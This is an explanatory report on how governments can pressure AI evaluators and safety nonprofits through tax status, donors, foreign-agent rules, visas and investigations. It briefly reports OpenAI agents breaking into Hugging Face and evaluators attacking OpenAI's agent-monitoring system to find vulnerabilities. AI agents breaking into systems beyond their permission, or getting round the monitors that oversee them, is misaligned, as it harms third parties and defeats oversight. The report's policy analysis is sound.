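# Government leverage over independent AI evaluators and safety nonprofits

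## Who evaluates AI systems, and what a government can reach

Third-party evaluators are organisations that test AI systems or review developers' safety practices and report what they find. They are separate from the companies that build the systems, and many are nonprofits. They work mostly on frontier models, the most capable current systems, and ask questions that a developer has reasons to answer in its own favour, such as whether a model might act against its users' intentions and whether anyone at the company would notice. Governments have long held legal powers over nongovernmental organisations through tax exemption, rules on foreign money, registration laws and visas, and officials in several countries have used those powers against critics. An AI evaluator needs the same permissions as any other charity, so a government that disliked its findings could use these powers against it.

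METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working text a model produces before it answers). According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities. METR also investigated the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about it in September 2026.

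An auditor, in the usual sense, has a narrower job, which is to check a company's conduct against a written standard, normally for a fee. There can't be much AI auditing of that kind yet because, as Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), no standards exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. Watchdogs monitor companies or governments and publish criticism. They can work from public documents if they don't have access to the systems they criticise, whereas evaluators usually need the company to let them in.

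Readers can trust a finding only as far as they believe the evaluator would have published the opposite one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new models are dangerous in some respect, and that an evaluator catches 80% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. If it issues no warning about a model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to about 17% (0.1 out of 0.6). If fear for its funding leads the evaluator to withhold half of its warnings, that chance falls only to 37.5% (0.3 out of 0.8), even though everything it publishes is true. Readers who can't tell whether an evaluator withholds warnings will have to trust even the honest ones less.

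Intimidation can affect an evaluator in the same way whether it comes from a company or a government. Pressure from companies is the more familiar worry. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, Anthropic had an obvious interest in hearing that the argument held up. Governments also have an interest in the results of evaluations, because they buy AI systems and promote the firms that make them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a president who increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A different administration that wanted to restrain a particular company might prefer a finding of danger and resent a clean one. A hostile government is therefore one whose officials, of any party, use legal powers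 to punish or deter findings or views they dislike.

### The arrangements at the end of 2026

Federal policy on testing frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a framework for examining advanced models before release. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that under the order a developer can work with the government to determine whether its model is a "covered frontier model", and can then give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not create a licensing or preclearance system.

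Officials finished the framework by their August deadline but did not publish it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that only participating companies would get the details. According to The Next Web, the government has classified the benchmarks and thresholds, but not the framework itself. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders cannot learn who the evaluators are, what criteria they apply or who the trusted partners are. If officials can admit or drop a partner without publishing their criteria, a nonprofit evaluator that they dropped over an unwelcome finding would have a hard time proving that was the reason.

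The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, and implies nothing about machines that outthink people.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

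- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning roughly whether it does what its developers intend
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor

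Six of the most important companies in the field have promised to use outside evaluators, which changes the demand for evaluators' work. But the accord adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and Basu found only a vague reference to future laws in it. A company that dismissed its evaluator would break only its promise. The accord also doesn't commit officials to refrain from pressing companies to pick friendlier evaluators.

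The choice of evaluators is also unsettled. Eleven days before the signing, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a race to decide which organisations would get the role. Some White House officials and AI executives already regarded the existing groups as too close to the leading companies. The candidates include ordinary contractors such as Booz Allen, which does a great deal of defence work and also evaluates AI systems for clients.

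Anthropic put its own version into practice on 15 October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators can examine it on the public's behalf and report conclusions with reasons. People who work inside the company can also observe a model during training and question the staff who make decisions about it,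 which visitors testing the finished product cannot do.

Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it kept a right to redact non-public information. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured in advance the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied heavily on the redacted material.

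This arrangement is reasonable, and probably better than no access. But the public sees the evaluator's conclusions without much of the best evidence, and has to trust the evaluator about what is missing. The credibility of a finding then depends almost entirely on the evaluator's reputation, so anyone in a company or government who wants to weaken the finding can target the evaluators without disputing the evidence.

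Anthropic can also end the access whenever it wants. Gyges (2026), who disputes METR's independence on other grounds too, points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have a statute to rely on. As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have passed no statute that specifically protects third-party AI evaluators or pays for their work. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drew up in July, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title but has not become law. Until something like it does, evaluators have only the legal protections that cover everybody. The First Amendment forbids officials from retaliating against a person or group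 for what they said, and any charity can appeal if the tax authority withdraws its exemption.

### Where the money comes from

US charities usually have 501(c)(3) status, named after a section of the tax code. A group with this status pays no federal income tax on money it raises and spends for its charitable purpose, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, the group may not support or oppose candidates for office, and it may lobby only within limits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, recognises the status and can revoke it.

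Private foundations are also charities. Their money typically comes from one person, family or company, and they mostly give it out as grants. They generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. A foundation can easily give to an established public charity, but giving to a body without that status requires extra checks and reporting, so the grantee's tax status matters to the foundation too.

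A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later, sometimes years later. Legally, the money belongs to the sponsor, which makes the final decision on where it goes. A single nervous sponsor can therefore hold up gifts from many donors, even if those donors have no concerns.

Government money also gives a government leverage, because both contracts and grants come with conditions. An agency uses a contract to buy a defined piece of work, such as a set of tests, and a grant to support a project without buying a product. US federal contracts commonly let the agency terminate for its own convenience, in which case the contractor can recover certain costs but has no right to finish the job.

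METR draws on most of these sources. Its supporters include foundations, individuals, pooled philanthropic funds and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a good deal of free model access from the companies. METR still raised about $71 million in philanthropic commitments in the six months to August 2026. But the rule that keeps it independent of the companies also makes it more dependent on charitable donors and public bodies, which are the sources a government can reach most easily.

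Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would make the evaluator less dependent on any one company. Government funding would too, but it would give officials leverage over the evaluator. Whether that is an improvement depends on who can stop the payments and why. Governments can also put pressure on a commercial evaluator such as Accenture, which sells them AI services and could lose that business.

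### A sample evaluator

A hypothetical organisation with fixed figures makes these exposures easier to compare. The sample evaluator is a US nonprofit with 501(c)(3) status that raises and spends $40 million a year. Of its income, $24 million comes from one private foundation, $4 million from other foundations, $8 million from individuals, and $4 million from a contract with a foreign government's AI institute. It holds $20 million in reserve. Twenty of its 80 staff work in the United States on visas.

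A government has leverage over an independent AI evaluator or safety nonprofit when it can make the group's money, legal standing, staff or access depend on officials' goodwill. The table lists where it can do this.

| Pressure point | What officials can do | What the sample evaluator has at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Tax status | Audit the group and withdraw its exemption | Donors' deductions; foundations' simplest way to give |
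| Donors | Investigate or threaten the people who fund it | $36 million a year, two-thirds of it from one foundation |
| Grants and contracts | Cancel an award or decline to renew it | No US award; a $4 million contract that a foreign government controls |
| Registration | Require it to register and disclose as the agent of a foreign principal | The same $4 million contract |
| Records | Demand documents by subpoena | Donor files, staff emails, developers' confidential material |
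| Visas | Refuse, delay or revoke them | 20 of 80 staff |
| Official recognition | Withhold approval, or steer developers to someone else | Access to the models it tests |

The evaluator's largest exposure is funding concentration, the share of income that comes from an organisation's largest few sources. One foundation supplies 60% of its income. If that foundation stopped paying, the evaluator would be short $24 million a year, and its reserve would last ten months at the current rate of spending. To live within the remaining $16 million, it would have to lay off about 48 of its 80 people, assuming that costs scale with staff. Officials might be able to cause this with just a letter to the foundation, without acting against the evaluator itself.

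Money doesn't solve visa problems. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and an evaluator that lost 20 trained people at once would probably struggle to replace them at any salary.

The foreign contract brings in only a tenth of the evaluator's income, and the reserve could cover its loss for five years. But it is also the only entry in the accounts that ties the evaluator to a foreign government, so the evaluator's own government could demand that it register as a foreign agent and could subpoena the correspondence behind the contract. If the evaluator has employee-like access to the companies it tests, a broad enough subpoena could also cover their confidential material. Those companies might then be reluctant to give it access again.

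## What US officials have said and done about AI safety groups

US officials have mostly targeted AI safety groups with letters and public attacks, which have no legal force. Members of Congress wrote the letters between December 2023 and July 2026, and the attacks came close together in September 2026. Public reports show only one legal step involving an evaluator, an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The investigation extends in some way to METR, but reports differ on whether the FTC suspects METR of anything or just wants its information.

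### Letters from Congress

On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats, the leaders of the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees, sent the earliest letter to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute after an executive order from President Biden, and it planned to pay outside groups for research. Rep. Foushee's office (2023), in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, presented the letter as a call for care over who got the money.

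The six members named no grantees, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cites two people with knowledge of the plans who said that RAND, a large policy research organisation, was one of the grantees. In a footnote, the members cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

Congress funds NIST's grants, so it can fairly ask what standard the research has to meet. But peer review would be an awkward standard for evaluators because it usually takes months. METR, by contrast, published its assessment of Anthropic's October research on 5 November. An evaluator that had to wait for a journal would often be reporting on a model that the developer had already replaced. The signers weren't hostile to evaluation itself. One of them, Jay Obernolte, later drafted the FRONTIER Act,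 which includes provisions on independent evaluation.

On 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a UK-based nonprofit that researches AI policy. Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which Democrats controlled. GovAI was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco that week with the British government's AI Safety Institute, partly about how to evaluate models. Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people acting for foreign principals to register and make disclosures. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he listed GovAI's political activities: it had commented on federal AI policy and spoken at a Senate forum, and its staff had lobbied in Washington.

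According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz had requested a Justice Department investigation. But his letter requested only documents, mainly GovAI's registration date and its correspondence with the department, to help with what FedScoop described as his own probe. A senator in the minority can't normally compel an answer to such a request. GovAI said it was aware of the request, as Coulter reported for Reuters.

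Most of Cruz's evidence showed that GovAI was British. Its director lived in the UK, most of its board were foreign citizens, and its American branch had only a "virtual office". But a group has to register if it acts for a foreign principal, at that principal's direction or with its money. The only evidence Cruz gave of this was the joint conference and some "research collaborations" with the British institute. He cited no payment or instruction. At one point he called GovAI the principal, which would make somebody else the agent. He also objected to GovAI's opinions, which he described as left-wing social policy, and wrote that people who warn of AI risks are trying to gain control over the flow of information.

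The most important part of Cruz's letter for evaluators is a footnote on FARA's exemption for academic and scientific work. Cruz argued that the exemption covers only groups that do nothing else, citing 2023 Justice Department advice that any political activity forfeits it. On that reading, an evaluator that testified to the Senate or commented on a draft rule could no longer claim the exemption. The sample evaluator, which has a $4 million contract from a foreign government's AI institute, has a closer tie to a foreign state than any that Cruz documented for GovAI.

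On 4 June 2026 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two Republican colleagues wrote to the FBI director and the president's council of science advisers to ask for a briefing on what the administration was doing about foreign influence campaigns against American AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the three members relied on studies by two advocacy groups. The Bitcoin Policy Institute had written about organisations funded by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in Shanghai, who denies working at the direction of the Chinese Communist Party. Power the Future had complained more generally about billionaires who fund American nonprofits to turn the public against data centres. Many AI safety groups also depend on very rich donors, so an official could apply the complaint about billionaires to them much more easily than the one about China.

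On 21 July Representative Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans wrote to the Justice Department about advocacy linked to China on data centres and export controls (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They asked the department to investigate breaches of the disclosure laws and to say whether organisations that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. The letter names no AI evaluator and does not concern model testing, so it is not an attack on evaluators.

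The members also asked more broadly whether nonprofits are being used to hide foreign influence on American technology policy. An official who wanted to could read that as covering an evaluator with a foreign contract. The Justice Department may already have been acting against some of the groups in question, since the members cited a Fox News report that it had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing organisations. NSPM-7, a September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence, had told agencies to examine how nonprofits get their money.

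### The campaign against effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. People who join promise to give at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities they can find. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

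The same kind of arithmetic leads some of them to AI safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a $10 million grant lowers by one in a million the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive. On average it would save 8,000 lives at $1,250 each, which few health charities could match. The estimated benefit is much larger for "longtermists", who give great weight to people not yet born. These estimates depend entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to measure.

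Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a funder with links to the movement and has put a lot of money into this work. It reportedly gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident, with a $36 million grant.

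In mid-September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, the administration began attacking the effective altruism movement. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collects the main statements. On 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". His quoted remarks don't mention effective altruism, but the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser who used to run the administration's AI policy, placed groups with links to the movement in what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an effort to cast effective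 altruists as the enemy.

The following week, a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". His main target was Dario Amodei, who says he isn't a member of the movement. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", he listed personal ties, including that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to a man who once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety.

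The critics' serious argument is that a single network of donors with one view of AI funds the research that finds danger, the advocates who use that research to demand laws, and some of the journalism that covers both. They say these groups then cite one another as if each had reached the same conclusion separately, which leads politicians to think there is a consensus. Crozier (2026) made this charge in the *Washington Examiner*, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Sacks adds that the regulation these groups want could make the United States less competitive. The movement also has critics outside the Republican Party, including a Democratic donor with an investment in an AI company, who told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

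The critics are right that it matters whether the warnings are independent. If a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and three groups each catch 80% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm on 20% of safe ones, then three warnings from groups that worked separately raise the chance that the model is dangerous to about 98%. If two of the groups are just repeating the first, the chance is 80%, so a reader who thought the warnings were independent would be far too confident.

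Groups that share a donor aren't necessarily repeating each other, though. A funder can pay for two teams that test the same model with different methods and get different answers. Shared funding matters more when outsiders can't rerun a test or inspect the logs and have to trust the evaluator's judgement. This is a problem for embedded evaluators, because a company can redact the evidence behind their conclusions, as Anthropic did with METR's.

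Funding for AI safety groups may also become harder to separate from AI companies. Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety donations is on hold until AI companies go public, presumably because some likely donors own shares in them. An evaluator can refuse gifts from a developer's current employees, as METR does, and still depend on a foundation whose wealth rises with that developer's share price.

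Disclosure and a wider range of funders would partly answer the critics. Attacks on the donors could easily narrow that range by scaring off the more cautious ones. Evaluators would then depend even more on the few who remain, who would probably be the people most committed to the movement.

Forlini interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. The campaign doesn't seem to have persuaded the public so far. She cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and she finds that hostility to AI has grown since the campaign began. But officials can worry a foundation's trustees even if the public isn't persuaded.

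### Who gets to be an evaluator

Some facts support the White House officials who think existing evaluators are too close to the AI companies. Curi reported in September that critics had singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism and the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

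An investigator's marriage to a member of OpenAI's foundation board is the kind of conflict an auditing firm would have to manage, and readers should know about it. But the complaint is odd coming from an administration that wants the industry to police itself, since OpenAI's own staff would hardly be less suspect as investigators. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they want.

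Officials can influence which evaluators developers choose, even without legal power over the choice. Developers want government contracts and fewer investigations, and Anthropic, which the Pentagon has designated a supply-chain risk, has more reason than most to avoid another dispute. If an official signaled that one evaluator was acceptable and another was not, a company might well choose accordingly. The rejected evaluator would have no official decision to appeal. The sample evaluator could keep all of its $40 million and still have no models to test.

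The remaining evaluators would also learn from this. A defence contractor has no awkward links to effective altruism, but like Accenture it could lose government business over an unwelcome finding. Officials who really wanted to address conflicts of interest could publish a rule covering family ties, recent employers, donors and government contracts, and apply it to everyone. Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule to the companies.

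### The FTC investigation

The FTC's investigation is more serious for evaluators than anything officials said in September, because the agency has legal powers. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, the day after the White House accord was signed. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating the leading AI labs and "a prominent safety watchdog" over the potential dangers of their technology. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026), citing CBS News, reported that the agency planned to request information from METR and other organisations.

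The FTC seems more likely to want METR as a source of information. The agency is looking at whether companies broke the FTC Act, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices and generally doesn't apply to genuine charities. METR sells nothing to consumers, but it knows a great deal about how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face.

There is no good evidence that the FTC opened the investigation to punish METR for its findings. An official told the *New York Post* that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began it before the Hugging Face incident. If so, METR's report on that incident can't have been the cause. But the *Post* also quoted a senior official who said the investigation began "a few weeks ago", which is hard to reconcile with the first account. No one has said when METR became part of the investigation.

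The FTC sent its first formal demands on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each received more than 50 pages of requests about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. These were civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. A person familiar with the matter told Curi that "third party AI organizations" would get demands later. On 26 October the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only companies to have received document demands, and the agency repeated that more organisations would follow.

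No public report has surfaced of METR receiving a demand. Coverage of the FTC investigation and the September campaign also doesn't mention any AI evaluator facing a tax audit, a visa action or a demand to register as a foreign agent. This is only moderately reassuring, because federal law keeps tax audits confidential, and an evaluator might prefer not to disclose that one of its researchers had just lost a visa.

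## How a US charity loses its tax exemption, and what the loss costs

If the IRS audited an AI evaluator and decided to revoke its exemption, the evaluator would keep the exemption until it had lost an internal appeal, which could easily take more than a year. Section 501(p) of the tax code is much faster because it suspends a group's exemption, without an audit, as soon as the government designates the group as terrorist or as supporting terrorism. So far the government has used this section only against groups it accused of foreign links, and many lawyers doubt that it could lawfully be used against a purely domestic critic. In either case, the tax would be a small cost compared with the donations the evaluator could lose from foundations and other donors.

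### The tests a charity has to meet

A 501(c)(3) group must pursue one of the purposes listed in *Internal Revenue Code § 501*, which include science, education and "testing for public safety". Donors can't deduct gifts to a group that relies on the safety purpose alone, because the code's deduction rules omit it. AI evaluators therefore do better to call their work scientific or educational, even though the safety purpose sounds ideal for them.

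A hostile official could argue that an evaluator's work isn't scientific research, because Treasury regulations exclude ordinary product testing or inspection of the kind companies do in the course of business. The evaluator could answer that nobody has a routine test for whether a model might deceive its developer, and that it publishes its methods. This is a good answer, but it is weaker if a company redacts most of the evaluator's findings. A charity also can't serve private interests, so an evaluator that worked mainly inside one company would have to show that any benefit to the company was incidental.

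Courts enforce the ban on campaigning. In *Branch Ministries v. Rossotti* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the revocation of a church's exemption over newspaper advertisements that urged Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton. An evaluator can publish an alarming report a week before an election, but it can't urge readers to vote against a senator because of the findings.

By default, a charity's lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what it does, which is a vague limit. Most charities can opt for a fixed limit on spending instead. For the sample evaluator, which spends $40 million a year, the limit would be $1 million, of which it could spend $250,000 on urging the public to contact legislators. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, so comments on an agency's draft rule don't count. Neither does technical advice that a congressional committee has requested in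 writing. An evaluator could therefore comment on federal AI policy without using any of its allowance. GovAI made such comments, and Senator Cruz later held them against the group under FARA.

### From audit to lawsuit

The IRS rarely audits charities. In fiscal 2024 it closed 1,955 audits, about one for every 770 charities, and proposed revocation in 87 of them, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Understanding the Risk of 501(c)(3) Revocation*. Of those audits, 1,212 (62%) came from referrals, claims and other casework, often after someone alleged that the charity had broken the rules. Anyone can make such an allegation, including a member of Congress, but federal law forbids the president from requesting an audit. In 2015 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that weak controls at the IRS raised the risk that staff would select groups for audit because of their political views.

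The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) calculates that the IRS examined 33% more exempt organisations' annual returns in fiscal 2025 than in 2024. But 2024 was an unusually low year, and the firm's figures imply that the 2025 total was still about 36% below that of 2021. *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), from the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), counts completed examinations differently and reports a 15% fall over the same four years. The division responsible for these examinations also lost about 32% of its staff between January 2025 and January 2026. That probably means fewer and slower audits overall, though the remaining staff could still focus on a handful of critics.

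The IRS starts an audit with a letter or phone call and a list of documents it wants. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) explains in *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (2026) that agents can work by mail, meet the charity's representatives at an IRS office or visit the charity. They can inspect its books and question its staff. They can also issue a summons to a third party, such as the charity's bank, though they normally have to warn the charity first. For an embedded evaluator, the developer it works with would be an obvious third party to summon.

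If the recipient refuses to comply, the IRS has to ask a federal court to enforce the summons. The court checks that the investigation has a legitimate purpose and that the documents are relevant to it. A charity that can point to specific facts suggesting bad faith may question IRS officials about their reasons. This is useful if a senior official has already denounced the charity in public.

The agents may close the case without changes, give advice, negotiate an agreement or propose revocation. If they propose revocation, the charity receives what lawyers call a "30-day letter", because it has 30 days to protest. An appeals officer considers the protest and meets the charity's representatives without the agent who ran the audit. The officer can clear the charity, settle or uphold the revocation. Most of the times below come from *How the IRS Can—and Cannot—Revoke Federal Tax-Exempt Status*,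 by the lawyer Jeffrey Tenenbaum.

| Stage | How long it takes | Exemption in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Several months at least, often much longer | Kept |
| Written protest | 30 days, unless the IRS agrees to more | Kept |
| Appeal inside the IRS | No fixed limit | Kept |
| Final letter | Immediate effect, which the IRS can backdate | Lost |
| Petition to a court | Within 90 days after the IRS mails the final letter | Lost |
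| Lawsuit | No fixed limit | Lost unless the court restores it |

Section 7428 of the tax code lets the charity ask the US Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington to declare that it still qualifies. Only the charity can bring this suit, not its donors, according to the IRS's *Charitable organizations exemption applications*. The charity must normally finish its appeal inside the IRS first, but a group can sue sooner if the IRS has given no final answer 270 days after the group asked for a ruling. Tenenbaum says the IRS can't revoke the exemption during a suit that begins before the final letter. If the suit begins after that letter, individuals can still deduct gifts of up to $1,000 each while it is pending.

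IRS rules generally protect donors from a backdated revocation if they relied on the agency's public list of charities before it announced the revocation, although Fox Rothschild warns that donors might have to amend old tax returns. The main exceptions to this protection are donors who knew about the problem or helped to cause it.

The IRS can also leave the exemption in place and reclassify a public charity as a private foundation. An evaluator that relies on a few large donors runs this risk even if they keep giving. A public charity that lives on donations normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years, and a private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total. The sample evaluator's contract would probably be excluded as payment for services, which leaves $36 million a year. Its main foundation gives $24 million of that,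 but only $720,000 counts. If every other gift counted in full, public support would be $12.72 million, or 35%. If one individual gave $2 million of those other gifts, the share would fall below a third, and the evaluator would have to pass a looser IRS test that weighs its circumstances.

### Illegal purposes and public policy

Charities have been able to sue under section 7428 only since 1976. In 1974, the Supreme Court refused to let Bob Jones University, a Christian university in South Carolina, block a revocation in advance. That ruling and another on the same day left the IRS free to revoke a charity's status "in its absolute discretion", according to *Contesting Adverse IRS Determinations Through Declaratory Judgment Actions*. To challenge the revocation, the university had to lose its exemption, pay some tax and sue for a refund. It paid $21 in unemployment tax on one employee, and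 the case returned to the Supreme Court as *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983).

The university had admitted no Black students until 1971, and it still banned interracial dating and marriage, which it believed the Bible forbade. Section 501(c)(3) doesn't mention race, but the Court ruled, eight to one, that a charity must serve the public and can't act contrary to established public policy. It also rejected the university's religious-freedom argument, because the government had a compelling interest in ending racial discrimination in education. Justice Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, agreed that Congress could deny exemptions to such schools but thought it hadn't.

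Under the ruling, the IRS needs much more than a conflict with the current administration's wishes to find that a charity violates "public policy." The Court said that the IRS should act only where there was no doubt about the violation, and it relied on decades of agreement among Congress, the courts and presidents that racial segregation in schools was wrong. Justice Powell agreed with the result but worried about an IRS that required charities to share the government's views. According to ICNL, the agency has used the doctrine almost exclusively against racial discrimination in education. An official who argued that an evaluator's warnings undermined American dominance in AI would have only a contested policy preference to cite.

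The illegality doctrine is easier to stretch. A charity can't have an illegal purpose, and it can lose its exemption if illegal acts make up a substantial part of its activities. The law has no settled definition of "substantial", as the tax scholar Ellen Aprill pointed out in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trump's Order to Investigate Liberal Groups Is Likely to Face Legal Challenges* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Suspending the Tax-Exempt Status of Terrorist and Terrorist Supporting Organizations* (2024) reports that the IRS has used ordinary revocation at least once against a charity it suspected of supporting a terrorist organisation.

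A March 2025 executive order on student-loan forgiveness doesn't change the rules for charities, but it shows how far this administration might try to go. It defines a "substantial illegal purpose" to include aiding immigration violations and breaking state laws on trespass or public nuisance. For an AI evaluator, the most plausible accusation is probably hacking, since some evaluators test whether models can break into computers, and a test can reach computers outside its intended scope. One such accident would not amount to a purpose or a substantial activity. An evaluator that kept running these tests after several accidents would find it harder to defend itself.

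### Suspension without an audit

Congress added section 501(p) in 2003 as part of its response to the September 11 attacks. The IRS's *Suspension of Tax-Exempt Status of Terrorist Organizations under IRC 501(p)* (2024) sets out the designations that trigger it:

- a terrorist designation under immigration law
- a designation under a terrorism-related executive order that imposes sanctions, using the president's emergency economic powers or the United Nations Participation Act
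- a designation under an executive order that rests on "any federal law", identifies the group as supporting or engaging in terrorism, and refers to section 501(p)

The suspension begins when the government publishes the designation and ends when it withdraws every designation that applies. Donors can't deduct gifts during the suspension. ICNL's *Federal Terrorism Law and U.S. Civil Society* (2026) counts nine US nonprofits that have lost their exemption this way. Administrations of both parties sanctioned them, in each case for allegedly supporting foreign people or organisations involved in terrorism.

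No president has suspended a charity's exemption with an order based on "any federal law". The wording doesn't limit such an order to foreign groups, but it requires some other law to supply the authority, and it is unclear which law lets a president designate an American group with no foreign connection. An American Bar Association panel thought none does, according to Nonprofit Law Blog. ICNL thinks President Trump's September 2025 order calling antifa a "domestic terrorist organization" also had no statutory basis. Government lawyers might argue that section 501(p) itself supplies the authority, but that looks circular, because the section attaches a tax consequence to designations and doesn't create a power to make them. No court has ruled on the question.

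Jason Blazakis, who for more than a decade ran the State Department office that handled terrorist designations, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that designating domestic groups was "always a no-go" unless they were clearly arms of foreign actors. He expects the First Amendment to stop any attempt to do so, even in today's courts. An evaluator would also have a strong argument that it doesn't meet the definitions section 501(p) borrows, which involve violence or crimes such as hijacking and sabotage.

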